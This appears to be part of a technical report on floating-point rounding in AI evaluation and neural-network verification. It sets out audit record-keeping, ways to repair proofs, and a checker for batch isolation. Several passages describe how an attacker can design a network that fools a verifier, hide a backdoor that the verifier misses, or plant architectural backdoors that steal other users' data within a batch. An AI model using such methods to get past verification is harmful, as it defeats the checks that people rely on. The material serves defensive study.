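| Model and deployment | A hash of the weights, type and number of GPUs, software and kernel-library versions, and number formats for weights, intermediate values, sums and cache |
| Batch | Batch sizes and cache use, or the batch-invariant mode and proof that it was on |
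| Prompts | The exact tokens, including the template, system instructions and any inserted date |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, all seeds, and who chose them |
| Scoring | The program or model that labelled the replies, its own settings, and how many labels a person checked |
| Repetition | Number of runs in separate processes, and how many texts, labels and verdicts changed |
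| Agents | Tool outputs, errors, times, order of arrival, and the starting state of the sandbox |

Variation in scoring is easy to overlook. Many tests use a language model as the judge, and on a busy server it can give the same reply two different labels. The tester should run the judge deterministically too, or score some replies twice to measure how often the labels differ.

A configuration file doesn't prove which settings a run actually used. Zhang and Chu read the precision settings back from the software before scoring and multiplied two test matrices with a known product. On NVIDIA GPUs, the error with TF32 was more than 100 times as large as with strict FP32, so this quick test shows which one is active. They acknowledge that their records are incomplete because they hadn't logged the kernel-library version for any run or the batching settings for the vLLM runs. An auditor who can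 reach a model only through a company's online service can't make these checks and should mark the deployment as unverified.

The report should give the spread between deployments separately from the uncertainty from sampling people or prompts. For the employment audit of the 24-billion-parameter model, the result could read: "The selection gap ranged from 0.042 to 0.057 across four deployments, and the limit was 0.05. For the strict FP32 reference, the 95% sampling interval was 0.043 to 0.070. The FP8 deployment passed, and the reference failed."

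## Making a proof about a network hold for the arithmetic that runs

A safety test covers only the inputs that someone tried, however many seeds it uses. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a given range. The usual property is robustness, which means that no small change to an image changes its label. If x is the image, N(x) the network's scores and ε the largest permitted change, the verifier tries to prove that

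‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies label(N(x′)) = label(N(x)), for every x′.

A complete verifier is designed to always find either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one is faster but sometimes reaches no verdict. With few exceptions, both kinds assume exact real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its results, so the proof is about a slightly different function from the one that runs.

### A proof that fails in another order

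The imaginary machine with three significant digits now runs a network that scores the label "cat" as 10 plus the total brightness of four pixels, and "dog" as 10.1 for every image. In one image, all four pixels have a brightness of 0.06, and each may change by up to 0.02. The lowest possible score for "cat" is 10 + 4 × 0.04 = 10.16, which is 0.06 above "dog", so the label can't change in exact arithmetic.

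| How the machine adds | All pixels at 0.06 | All pixels at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 10.24, cat | 10.16, cat |
| Pixels first, then 10 | 10.2, cat | 10.2, cat |
| 10 first, then each pixel | 10.4, cat | 10.0, dog |

The property that the verifier proved holds for a program that adds the pixels first, but not for one that starts from 10, because that program rounds away each pixel of 0.04. The margin of 0.06 is smaller than the machine's rounding step of 0.1 for numbers of this size.

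### Verified networks that failed when they ran

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in practice. They trained two small networks to be robust, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They ran the same weights through five of PyTorch's implementations of convolution, an operation that slides a small filter over the image. For each implementation, they searched for an image that differed from a certified image by no more than the permitted amount but got a different label.

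| Convolution program | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. Jia and Rinard had adjusted the certified images to lie close to the limit of what MIPVerify would accept, so these counts don't show how often an ordinary certificate is false.

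Rounding in the verifier can also make its result wrong. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed a small network to cause such an error in the verifier MIPVerify. Both used the same 64-bit format but added numbers in different orders. MIPVerify passes its calculations to a separate solver, whose order of operations is hard to control. With each of three solvers, it reported that every permitted input had the same label, although many had a different one. Rounding hid a whole region of the network's behaviour, not just inputs near a boundary. They also describe how such a network could add a backdoor to a digit classifier without the verifier detecting it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input.

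A property proven by a verifier that makes no rounding errors of its own can still fail when the network runs. Someone can design a network that has the property in exact arithmetic and on most machines, but swaps its two classes in one particular deployment.

Incomplete verifiers may be safer against rounding error because they overestimate how sensitive a network is, which leaves some slack. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this slack is enough, using a formally verified verifier that computes with exact fractions. On three ordinary networks in FP32, Murray found false certificates only for changes to the input of about 0.000002 or less, far below any change of practical interest. At the normal limits, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of the test images found none.

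The result was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray made the digit network's rounding errors about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the photograph network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The verifier couldn't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it didn't account for rounding. A real-number proof may therefore be enough for a network its owner trained, but not for one an untrusted party submits for approval.

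### Leaving room for every rounding error

One fix is to calculate the largest possible total rounding error and accept a proof only if its margin exceeds that. In the cat example, every order takes four additions, each with a rounding error of at most 0.05, so the score can be off by at most 0.2. A margin above 0.2 would be safe in any order.

For a sum of n floating-point numbers that round to nearest, the standard bound is

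|computed − exact| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. The order does not appear in the formula, so the bound covers every order. If 2,048 numbers have absolute values that add up to 100, an FP32 sum is within about 0.012 of the exact one. If the running total were in BF16, u would be 2⁻⁸ and (n − 1)u would be about 8. The denominator would then be negative, and the formula would give no bound at all.

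Murray builds bounds of this kind into a method that starts from the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin between two labels can change as the input changes. The ordinary check certifies an image if its margin m satisfies m > Lε. The new check is, in outline,

m > Lε + D,

where D covers the rounding errors in the margin of the original image and of every image within ε of it. A larger L can't replace D, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

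With this repair, the check rejects some networks that are in fact robust. The program that adds the pixels first keeps the label "cat" for every permitted change, but it fails the check because its margin of 0.06 is below the required 0.2. Murray's method lost few certificates on most of the networks tested. It lost more on the photograph network, but measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of them. A looser bound can lose many more certificates. The GPU version of ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding but has a looser bound, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in FP32.

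Jia and Rinard warn against trying to account for rounding error by slightly reducing the claimed robustness, for example by verifying a network for input changes up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. The reduction isn't guaranteed to be larger than the rounding error, and an attacker who designs the network can make sure that it isn't.

A bound also holds only for the arithmetic it describes. Murray assumes that every operation rounds to nearest. This appears to fail on an A100's tensor cores, which drop extra digits, so a proof for them would need to allow for more error in each addition. Murray also assumes that functions between layers involve no rounding, which excludes the exponentials in attention, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

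The same kind of bound can also help settle disputes over what a provider ran. *TAO* (2025) accepts a result if each operation stays within a tolerance, which it sets from guaranteed IEEE 754 bounds and from measured errors. The tolerance lets the provider keep its ordinary fast kernels. If a result is disputed, *TAO* narrows the disagreement to a single operation and checks that one.

### Proving the property for one order

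The other repair is to choose one order of operations and prove the property for the program that uses that order. In the cat example, a verifier that imitates the three-digit machine and adds the pixels first would find a lowest score of 10.2 and certify the image that the first repair rejected. The certificate would not apply to the program that starts from 10.

The proof then assumes determinism. With ordinary kernels, it would cover only the passes that happened to use the order of operations it assumes. Batch-invariant kernels let the proof cover every batch, but a new library version or GPU type may still invalidate it. Jia and Rinard recommend that any verifier state which inference programs its results apply to.

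Fixing the order on the server isn't enough. Zombori and colleagues suspect that an attacker could exploit any fixed order if the verifier's model of the computation doesn't match it. They argue that the verifier should examine the network as it runs, which makes the task much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by running general software verifiers on the network's code. Many attempts ran out of time or ended with an inconclusive or incorrect verdict, so this approach, though more precise in principle, isn't yet very practical.

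A coarser network can avoid the choice between the two repairs. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the values passed between layers to multiples of s₀ and the weights to multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If E is the largest error that any program could make, and

s₀s₁ > 2E,

then rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ gives the exact answer in any order. For example, if the exact sums are multiples of 0.01 and no program is wrong by more than 0.004, a computed 3.1237 must stand for 3.12. Integer inference achieves the same thing by never rounding the sums in the first place.

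### Checking that compiled code keeps the order

A proof for one order needs assurance that the compiled kernel follows that order. Source code doesn't settle this, because the compiler decides which thread holds which numbers. Yang and colleagues show how this affects a sum in Triton. If two threads hold four of eight numbers each, the standard compiler produces

(((a₁ + a₂) + a₃) + a₄) + (((a₅ + a₆) + a₇) + a₈).

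If four threads hold two numbers each, it produces

((a₁ + a₂) + (a₅ + a₆)) + ((a₃ + a₄) + (a₇ + a₈)).

The modified compiler can always add neighbours first, in the same kind of balanced tree that keeps results identical across GPU counts. For eight numbers, the tree needs only three rounds of additions, the fewest possible, so fixing the order need not reduce how much the GPU can do in parallel. The compiler can also move numbers between threads for speed, since that no longer affects the bits. On two types of GPU, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed of versions with no fixed order. Six of the ten kernels on the H100 matched or beat the unordered version, but on the newer GB300 all but one were slower, and the slowest ran at 57% of the unordered version's speed.

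Yang and colleagues also wrote a checker that decides whether two compiled kernels give the same bits without running either. It reads the assembly code and reconstructs the tree of additions behind each output. It treats a + b and b + a as equal, which is correct in floating-point arithmetic, but treats different groupings as different. If the trees match, the kernels give the same bits. If the checker can't interpret an instruction, it compares the text of the code instead. It may therefore report a difference between two kernels that give the same bits, but it should never declare two kernels equal when they aren't.

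In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels, every pair that the checker declared equal produced the same bytes. Its grouping was exact for ordinary matrix multiplication, where it put all 6,304 versions in one group. For FlashAttention, it missed most of the matches, splitting 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups when their outputs formed only 266.

Attention is harder because its rounding depends on more than the order of a sum. The kernel processes keys in blocks and scales its weights by the largest score so far. At each block j it rescales the previous total before adding the new values:

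Oⱼ = αⱼOⱼ₋₁ + Σ pₜvₜ.

Here O is the running output, α is the correction for a new largest score, and p and v are the weights and values in the block. Multiplying by α rounds the running output once per block, so 1,000 keys cause 16 of these roundings with blocks of 64 and eight with blocks of 128. Yang and colleagues describe what would determine the exact bits of attention's output, but they have not built a kernel or an exact checker for attention.

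For matrix multiplication, the checker could replace the slow measurements that Detent avoids. A server could then regain some speed by selecting a kernel for each batch from those the checker had already found to be equal.

The guarantee covers only the assembly code. NVIDIA's assembler turns that into machine code and may regroup additions that it classifies as safe to move. In some cases the GPU driver generates the machine code when the program loads, so a driver update could change the output bits of a kernel that had passed the check.

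### Proving that requests in a batch do not mix

A fixed order of arithmetic makes a reply independent of the batch only if data from the other requests never enters its computation. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) prove that this condition holds for individual models in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. They were guarding against sabotage, in which someone alters a model's structure so that one user can read or control another user's replies in the same batch.

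The Batch Isolation Checker analyses the model's graph, a list of its operations and the data that passes between them. It numbers the users in the batch and gives every value two labels, the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. The weights have neutral labels, so multiplying a weight by a value from user 2 gives a result labelled (2, 2). Adding a value from user 5 to that result gives (2, 5), and the unequal labels show that two users' data may have mixed. Later operations can only lower the first label or raise the second, so the labels stay unequal. If both labels on every output match that output's own user, the checker has proved non-interference, meaning that no user's input can affect another's output.

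Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files. It proved isolation for 361 and found leaks in 269. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050, since the analysis needs fixed data sizes, a recognisable batch dimension and a rule for every operation in the model. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

None of the 269 leaks appears to have been deliberate. They came from an operation that converts values to 8-bit integers using one scale computed for the whole batch. Shared FP8 scales cause the same problem. According to *Quantamination* (2026), several widely used systems compute scales this way by default or as an option, and an attacker can exploit the leak without altering the model.

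The proof assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly, that the server sends each reply to the right user, and that the code that manages the KV cache outside the graph leaks nothing. It doesn't cover timing. It also treats a sum as a single operation and ignores how a kernel groups the terms, so a model can pass and still give different bits when the batch size changes. Detent's conditions on the kernels and on how the server chooses them therefore need a separate check. Each proof holds for one set of input sizes, so a provider has to repeat the analysis for every size its server uses.
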